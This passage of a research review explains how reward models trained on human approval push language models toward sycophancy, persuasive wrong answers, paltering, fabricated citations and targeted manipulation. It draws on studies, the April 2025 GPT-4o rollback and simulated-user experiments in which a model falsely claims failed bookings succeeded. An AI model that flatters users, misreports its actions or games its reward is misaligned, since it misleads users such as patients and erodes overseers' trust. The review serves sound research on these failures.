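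The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. This is the best evidence for the theory because the answers used to measure the gap came from other models.

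They also compared the fine-tuned model with a publicly available version that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. That can happen even if most prompts favour correction, because the average change also depends on how large the gaps are and how undecided the base policy is. This comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test because the researchers did not train the model against the rewards they had measured.

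The figure of 30 to 40% is approximate for several reasons. Answers written on instruction to support the user may also sound warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may reflect style. Some prompts fit the definition of a false belief poorly. One asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer. The even split of candidates does not reflect how often a model would agree without being instructed to.

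The three reward models were small and not especially new. In the stronger ones that Fein and colleagues tested, the bias varied widely by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured a user's wrong suggestion in about 12% of cases on a question set called PlausibleQA but in 51% on multiple-choice school mathematics. An average over many subjects could hide a serious bias in the one that matters to a particular user.

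The theory also treats every prompt separately and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. An actual model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so if it learns to agree with users on questions of taste, it might also agree with them on questions about medicines, where the reward favours correction.

A biased reward may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also change their answers to match claims attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources presented as reliable. When the user and an outside source gave different wrong answers, the models more often followed the outside source. This suggests that agreeing with users is one instance of a broader tendency to give too much weight to any claim in the prompt. The two explanations are compatible, because this tendency would make a substantial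 share of the base policy's answers agree with the user, and a biased reward could then amplify that agreement. But a reward that discouraged agreement only with users might not make the patient any safer if he pasted in a mistaken forum post.

### A penalty that cancels the bias

If the reward pushes towards agreement, a developer can push back by subtracting points for it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops training from raising agreement above its base level. Among all policies that meet this condition on a given prompt, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. They prove that training with a corrected reward produces exactly this policy:

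$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda A(x,y)$$

The right value of $\lambda$ follows from the odds. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty multiplies them by a further $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The two factors cancel when

$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If this is negative, the reward already favours correction and $\lambda^{*}$ is zero. In the patient's example, $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^{\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.405 at every $\beta$, the same as the reward gap, and agreement stays at 20%. When scores vary within the groups, the average gap does not reliably predict the penalty needed. With the smooth and crude reassurances described above, the average gap is −0.04, but the penalty needed at $\beta=1$ is 0.88.

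The correction only stops the reward from increasing the model's agreement with false beliefs. A model that endorsed a dangerous belief 20% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues describe a version with a single penalty for all prompts. This version keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can rise on some prompts and fall on others.

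The formula applies the penalty only where the user is wrong, which is harder to do in practice. Suppose a developer applied it to every prompt, and a user correctly believed that two medicines were dangerous together. If the base policy confirmed this 90% of the time and the reward was otherwise neutral, a penalty of 0.405 at $\beta=5$ would cut confirmations to 54%. To avoid this, the developer would need a way to tell true beliefs from false ones during training, and could then use it to reward accuracy directly.

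The correction also requires a detector of agreement, and optimisation will tend to push the model towards answers that the detector misclassifies. For example, an answer to the patient could avoid phrases like "you're right" but mention only people who took both medicines without trouble. He would still hold his belief, and the detector would record no agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test their correction in training.

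Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input, and trained it on about 400 labelled examples. To keep the probe from classifying all agreement as sycophantic, they included questions about film reviews in which they labelled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the answer were wrong. The new reward was the original score minus a multiple of the probe's output, and they chose the multiple so that the original score still had more influence than the penalty.

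They tested the penalty by asking OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, to comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. A model that ignored the user's taste would be equally positive in both cases. GPT-4 judged the difference, and the comments were chosen by best-of-N sampling with up to 32 draws. With the original scores of UltraRM, a reward model trained on a mixture of human and machine preferences, the comments followed the user's taste more closely as N increased. With the penalty, they followed it less.

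With a second reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy fell as N increased even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's smaller size, or its training only on machine-generated preferences, might explain the difference between the two models. The result supports the idea that whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the particular reward.

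Shapira and colleagues cite this work as a validation of their penalty, but that overstates the evidence. The poems test whether a model's tone follows the user's taste, and a model that praises a poem somebody likes isn't endorsing a factual error. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a model against the new reward or measure how the penalty affected the general quality of the answers, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

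Results from Fein and colleagues, who tried to remove the signal for agreement from newer reward models, support the same caution. On one set of reasoning questions, the removal cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B backed wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on school mathematics, it raised the rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 75.6% to 88.7%.

### Can a model get stuck agreeing when honesty earns more?

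In Shapira and colleagues' account, a reward that clearly favours correction makes a model correct people more often. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that such a reward may not be enough if the model learns from an oversimplified picture of what people approve of. They apply Berk-Nash rationalizability, a concept from economic theory that describes how a decision-maker behaves when none of the explanations it can consider is correct.

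Their learner chooses between agreeing and being honest. Agreement wins approval with probability $p_S$ and honesty with probability $p_H$, but the learner can't represent these as two separate numbers. It has a single estimate, $\theta$, of how often agreement wins approval, and it assumes that honesty wins approval the rest of the time, $1-\theta$. If it agrees in a share $s$ of cases, the estimate that best fits its experience is

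$$\theta^{*}=s\,p_S+(1-s)(1-p_H)$$

and it prefers to agree whenever this is above one half.

Suppose people approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of agreeing ones. A learner that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would earn only 40%, and keeps agreeing. A learner that is always honest stays honest. The tipping point between these outcomes is agreeing 75% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues' theorem, honesty is the only stable outcome when the approval rate for honest answers, $p_H$, is above one half and the rate for agreeing ones, $p_S$, is below it. A learner that could estimate the two rates separately would need only $p_H>p_S$ to settle on honesty.

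To test this, they gave models from six families a series of queries containing factual errors, and rewarded agreement and honesty at rates from a ten-by-ten grid. Each run had 50 steps, and the prompt showed the model its ten most recent choices and rewards. The models were almost always honest where the theory predicts only honesty. Some runs settled on agreement and others on honesty when both choices were usually rewarded. The models switched between the two most often when both usually went unrewarded.

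These patterns match the theory, but simpler explanations would fit them too. A learner that repeats whatever just worked and switches after a failure would also get stuck on one choice when both are rewarded and alternate when neither is. Ten noisy observations are also not many to go on. The parameters did not change during the experiment, so it shows how the models react to rewards described in a prompt and may not show how training shapes them.

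The trap also depends on how people give feedback. If a rater must choose between one agreeing and one honest answer, the two approval rates add up to 100%. The learner's assumption is then correct, $\theta^{*}$ equals $p_S$ whatever the learner does, and the trap disappears. The trap can arise only when people judge answers one at a time, as with a thumbs-up button, because both kinds of answer can then be popular.

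### When the reward model itself is wrong

The amplification formulas describe what happens when a reward model reproduces its raters' preferences accurately. Reward models also make errors that don't come from the raters, and strong optimisation favours responses that exploit them. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or declines, which researchers call over-optimisation.

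Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the raters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and optimised answers against those. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

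$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, and for best-of-N the peak is at $d=a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold reward. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early.

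Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

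$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

so the useful KL budget increases only with the logarithm of the data. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would double the budget and raise the achievable gain by about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

This research treats the gold reward as correct by definition, so it measures how far a reward model departs from its raters and leaves out any errors the raters make. Collecting more comparisons helps against over-optimisation but does little about the raters' own preference for agreement.

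Keeping the policy close to its starting point also gives only modest protection. In the patient's example, raising agreement from 20% to 65.5% requires a KL divergence of about 0.49, less than the 0.64 for best-of-N with only four draws. A KL limit loose enough to allow any useful optimisation would probably allow this change too.

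## Does training for approval make answers less accurate, or only more convincing?

Training for approval can make a model give more wrong answers, or it can leave the number of errors much the same but make them harder to notice. To tell these harms apart, researchers have to measure correctness and people's opinions of the answers separately, before and after training. The over-optimisation experiments did not do this.

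Controlled experiments offer some evidence that training for approval makes answers less accurate and errors more convincing. Rewarding a shopping assistant for customer satisfaction made it state many more falsehoods, even though it had the correct information. The best-known evidence that training makes errors more convincing is weaker than it first seemed, because other researchers have reported major bugs in the code behind it. Models can also lose accuracy through imitation alone, so an assistant's inaccuracy does not by itself prove that its reward was bad.

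### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose answers they could check automatically. QuALITY is a reading test in which each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a collection of programming problems, which had an average of 34 tests each. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

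The researchers started from two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They fine-tuned each model on good examples, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

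People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

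| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

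Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the rise. After training, the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance.

The evaluators were no less careful than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each case, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. But a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument, much as the patient asking about his two medicines depends on the assistant's explanation.

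Before reinforcement learning, the model often argued badly for its wrong answers. Some arguments switched sides halfway, and others rested on invented, irrelevant quotations. After training, the model still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its conclusion. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because the model backed it with made-up economic statistics. Other arguments quoted the passage selectively or contained subtle errors about cause and effect.

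Reinforcement learning also changed the faulty programs, which had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests and still fail many of the official ones. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them hard to read and fell back on testing. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but it looked better to the person checking it. The reward favoured programs that pass the simple tests people write when they have ten minutes, though it did not measure readability or anyone's opinion.

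Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs automatically, using a classifier trained on a model's internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from their own model.

They also repeated the reinforcement learning using correctness as the reward, and tested the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself. On the reading questions, however, the arguments remained unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Rewarding only the right verdict might therefore produce correct advice that a patient has little reason to believe.

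### Bugs in the reward set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code for these experiments. They concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer intended). When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

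Even if their criticism is right, evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is unclear whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models. If a reward model lacks the information it needs to recognise a right answer, the model being trained can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. For the reading task, the appendix by Wen and colleagues lists the question and answer options as training inputs, but not the passage. The list may be abbreviated, since some of the model's arguments quote real fragments of the passage. But a reward model that judged arguments without the full text could hardly have rewarded accuracy.

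The programming reward has a different weakness. It relies on two easy tests, which are a poor check of a program, and a developer with 34 tests available would not normally train on the two easiest. The researchers defend the reward on the grounds that it tracked human verdicts well. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, while the correlation between true correctness and human verdicts was only 0.49. This makes the reward a fair imitation of hurried checking, but doesn't show that developers typically train models to write code this way.

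One experiment has been corrected, and the claims have not been reproduced. The rise of 18 to 24 points in errors accepted as correct is therefore best read as an illustration of what a bad reward could do. It is not a reliable estimate of what RLHF usually does, especially for the much larger models of 2026.

### More false claims from a model with the right information

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer loss of accuracy. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In the main experiment, an assistant in an online shop helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of the products' attributes. For the cheapest of three products, the table showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent, or didn't mention it.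 The 3,600 scenarios were split equally among these three cases.

A separate language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer. The table below compares Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's table showed | Said the feature was present, before and after | Claim matched the table, before and after |
|---|---|---|
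| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

On average across the three kinds of scenario, the assistant's claims matched the information it had 71% of the time before training and 44% afterwards. Accuracy improved only when the product had the requested feature, so a developer who tested the assistant on only those products would have recorded a gain of ten points. Satisfaction also rose, and after training more than 80% of replies received the top rating.

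Such a drop could mean that training had damaged the model's ability to read the table. To test for this, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its belief, $p$. They recorded the claim it made to the customer as $y$, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

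where $r$ is the correlation between the two. If claims follow beliefs exactly, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If claims have no relation to beliefs, the index is 1. A model that systematically claimed the opposite of what it believed would have a correlation of −1 and also an index of 0, since its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about 100 pairs of medicines. It gives 50 pairs a 90% probability of being safe together and the other 50 a 10% probability. If it tells patients that only the first 50 are safe, the index is 0. Suppose after training it also calls 40 of the other pairs safe, while its probabilities stay the same. The correlation between its probabilities and its claims drops to one third, and the index rises to 0.67.

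In the experiment, the index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. "Belief" here means only a probability measured with a differently worded question, but the result suggests that the model's information was better than its advice.

The medicines example also shows that the index can't distinguish indifference to truth from a strong bias towards good news. The assistant's score of 0.67 might suggest indifference, but all its errors run in the same direction, and it never calls a pair dangerous when it rates that pair as probably safe. The shopping results look more like bias, because false claims that a feature was present became more common while false claims that it was absent became rarer.

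### Misleading without a false statement

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. Liang and colleagues give the example of a reply that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF, apparently in percentage points.

Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers estimated how much worse customers' purchases turned out when a reply contained each kind of misleading language, holding the other kinds constant. On their scale of customer benefit, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed at a little over 0.5. A developer who checks each sentence for truth would miss paltering, because it misleads with true statements.

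These figures depend on categories that human annotators barely agreed on. Their agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model that did the labelling matched the annotators' majority label 70% to 90% of the time. The counts of false claims about products are more reliable because the claims could be checked against a table.

The effect was also much weaker outside the shopping scenarios. On 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 7.9%, and other kinds of misleading language rose by similar amounts. The trained models and the shopping scenarios came from the same earlier project, so the shopping scenarios were probably closer to the training than the others were. The reward was also unusually narrow, since it was based only on immediate satisfaction.

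A prompt can also make a model's language more misleading, without further training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants in the prompt that they served both the user and an institution with its own interests, unsupported claims rose by about 26% in two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bank or an insurer could therefore make its assistant's advice worse with instructions alone.

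### Warmer models make more mistakes

Raters like empathy as well as agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether training models to sound warmer makes them less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user's feelings, and told it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

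This was supervised fine-tuning, and it involved no reward at all.

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical examination questions. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The article's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions and presumably reflects particular models and kinds of prompt.

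The size of the effect depended on the personal remark that the researchers added to each question. The gap between the warm and the original models widened to 11.9 points when the remark expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when it showed deference to the model. Remarks about how much depended on the answer left the gap at 7.4, so there is no sign that the warm models compensated when the user mentioned the stakes, although this average combines high-stakes and low-stakes remarks.

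The warm models were also more sycophantic. When users included a wrong answer in their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In the article's example, a user feels low and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on school mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

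Ibrahim and colleagues checked the cause in several ways. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but the average effect fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length. To see whether any fine-tuning would do the same harm, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking the models to be warm in the prompt, with no training, also tended to reduce accuracy, though less consistently.

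The comparison with the cold models makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general caused the errors, but it doesn't fully separate warmth from other changes that tend to come with it. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o had softened some corrections while making them friendlier, the models would have learned to soften corrections too. A developer who used the same method to get warmer training examples would run the same risk.

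### What an experiment without rewards implies about rewards

The warmth experiment shows that models can lose accuracy when they learn a style by imitation, but it does not show that any reward has this effect. A reward for warmth might well do the same, and real reward models probably do give warmer answers higher scores, because raters like empathy.

Reinforcement learning could be better or worse for accuracy than fine-tuning on warm examples. Fine-tuning does nothing to discourage the falsehoods that come with the warm style, whereas a reward can penalise a warm answer that is false if the raters or the reward model detect the error. If they don't, optimisation may push the model further towards warmth than the examples would have. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between warmth and accuracy comes from ordinary human writing, earlier preference training or both.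 Their experiment can't settle the question because all five models had already been through instruction training.

The choice of training examples also seems to matter. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) looked for conversations that would make a model warm without making it compliant. They used the same public chat dataset as Ibrahim and colleagues, but had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the replies to be warm and calming. They reasoned that warmth and compliance always occur together in ordinary friendly conversations, while a difficult user gives the assistant a chance to be kind without giving in.

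In tests of four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on generic warm replies made two more likely to comply with harmful requests. The new training data made all four less likely to comply and still made their language warmer than before. Rewriting only the users' messages also improved safety, but it made two of the models less warm.

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the improvement over generic warm training was statistically significant in only three of eight comparisons. Their scoring was also crude, because it counted a reply as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". One of their examples of success answers a request for torture methods by apologising, claiming not to understand and offering to help if the user explains further.

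Cheung and Yang did not test whether their models corrected mistaken users. Their only measure of factual accuracy was the same broad knowledge test, on which scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Their work therefore gives no reason to revise the *Nature* result. But it makes it more plausible that the accuracy lost by training a model to be warm depends on what the training examples pair with warmth, and that a developer might reduce the loss with examples of warm but firm correction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither team tested this.

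### When preference training helps, and when the errors come earlier

Preference training has also coincided with gains in accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, the pretrained model they built it from. InstructGPT had received supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison does not show how much the reward contributed. But a benefit from the reward itself would not be surprising, because the reward models Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections higher than agreement on most prompts.

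To find out which training stage introduces an error, researchers need copies of the same model from every stage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used openly published copies to study invented references, which are a serious matter in legal and medical advice. It compared three model families, two from Tülu 3 and one from OLMo 2, at four stages: pretrained, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and at final release. Every version answered 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research, including some with no real source to cite.

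The share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose steeply, but most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used, and the share then levelled off. On questions about real but little-known works, the estimated rate was about 5% for the pretrained models and 57% for the final ones. A reward for approval therefore can't have caused most of the rise in these models, though the fine-tuning examples may reflect similar preferences.

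The pretrained models cited something in only 5% to 21% of their answers, so their low rate is not evidence of caution. The later levelling-off may also hide some harm, because Naboulsi counted answers rather than citations. An answer with three invented sources counted the same as an answer with one, and preference optimisation raised the number of citations per answer by 53% to 75%.

Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in the fine-tuned models from 34% to 74% and lowered it in the pretrained ones from 9% to under 1%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect on the fine-tuned models, so length alone does not explain the result. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, such as their number, with no data on whether the sources existed. It preferred the fine-tuned models' answers 86% of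 the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counted references without checking them would reward fabrication in the same way.

The measurements have weaknesses. Automatic database searches agreed with hand-checked labels only 46% of the time, so a language model with web access re-examined the doubtful cases. The labels used to validate that model came from a single person. Naboulsi registered his predictions in advance, including one that fabrication would rise fastest on little-known works, which it did not. He accepts that the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something, and that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward was the cause.

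## What happens when a deployed assistant is trained on its users' reactions?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and later named this change as a probable cause. This is the best-documented case of a reward for approval going wrong in a deployed product, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy because OpenAI published no measurement of how often the updated model's answers were false.

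### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For such updates, its staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. The April update combined new ways of using customer feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

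The company then ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. Some staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress and rarely to stop a launch.

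OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable test results against its testers' unease. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

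OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Such a reply could be dangerous, but one anecdote can't show how common these replies were or whether the previous version would have answered differently.

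### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown, and when it released and withdrew the model, but it was less certain why the model had become sycophantic. The longer of its two public accounts, dated 2 May 2025, gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

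One way to test this explanation would be to retrain the update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, but OpenAI reported no such experiment. It also did not publish the weights of its reward signals or a sycophancy score for either version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention memory or fresher data. It also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so the April update may have strengthened an existing influence.

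A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could add up to a harmful one. Take the patient who hopes to hear that his two medicines are safe together. Suppose that the primary reward scores a warning one point above a false reassurance, and that the thumbs signal scores the reassurance one point above the warning. If the thumbs signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, the reward gap in favour of reassurance is

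$$w-(1-w)=2w-1$$

The table applies the amplification formula from earlier, with $\beta=5$ and a base policy that reassures the patient 20% of the time.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Reward gap in favour of reassurance | False reassurances after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 1.2% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 8.4% |
| 60% | +0.2 | 40.5% |

A developer who moved from the first row to the second would still have a model that gives far fewer false reassurances than the base policy. A second change of the same size would produce a model that falsely reassures two in five patients. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer who tests each change separately can miss the point at which false reassurance becomes common.

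It is unknown how much the update harmed factual advice, but a model that agrees with users more often will probably agree with more of their mistakes.

### Why the A/B test agreed with the reward

The new reward signal and the A/B test meant to check its effects both relied on users' immediate reactions. Suppose 1,000 patients ask about a dangerous combination of medicines, and they give a thumbs-up to 50% of warnings and 70% of reassurances. A model that warns 80% of them would get a thumbs-up 54% of the time, while one that warns only 35% would get a thumbs-up 63% of the time. The A/B test would show a gain of nine points, even though the number of falsely reassured patients would rise from 200 to 650. Testing on a million patients would measure the gain more precisely but still not reveal the errors.

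A/B tests can reveal a gap between what Wen and colleagues call the training reward and the human reward, but not a gap between the human reward and correctness.

Timing makes this worse, because users can rate advice only on what they know at the time. By the time a false reassurance harms a patient, the thumbs-up is already in the training data, and the patient may never connect the harm with the conversation. Immediate ratings work better when users can see the result right away, for example when they run code and it crashes.

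After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users discover some errors over time, but a user who never discovers an error stays satisfied. Usage figures have a similar weakness, because Cheng and colleagues found that people are more willing to return to an assistant that affirms them. A later section discusses a different kind of reward, based on asking people about the outcome once it is known.

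### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on users' reactions could do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, some months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, labelled the best-rated ones as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the model on those labels.

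They tried this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in each.

- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded support for the idea. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had not tried.
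- **Advice on a first step.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. In the simulation they then enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, which the researchers concede is unrealistic.
- **Politics.** The model had often agreed with users' political views from the start, and it learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

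The researchers then tested whether the model would still learn harmful behaviour if only a few users rewarded it. In the therapy setting, they made 2% of users exploitable in this way, while the rest gave good feedback. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the exploitable users and answered the others appropriately. The background notes had given the model an easy cue by describing the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report the same result without that description.

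Training on users' reactions favours different answers for different people once the conversation contains clues about who they are, because average reward is highest when each user gets the answer they will rate best. Training on paid raters' scores allows less of this tailoring, because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

Harm confined to a few users is hard to see in an average. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after the training, even when every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would be ten million people. However, the 2% was a setting in the experiment, and nobody has measured the real share.

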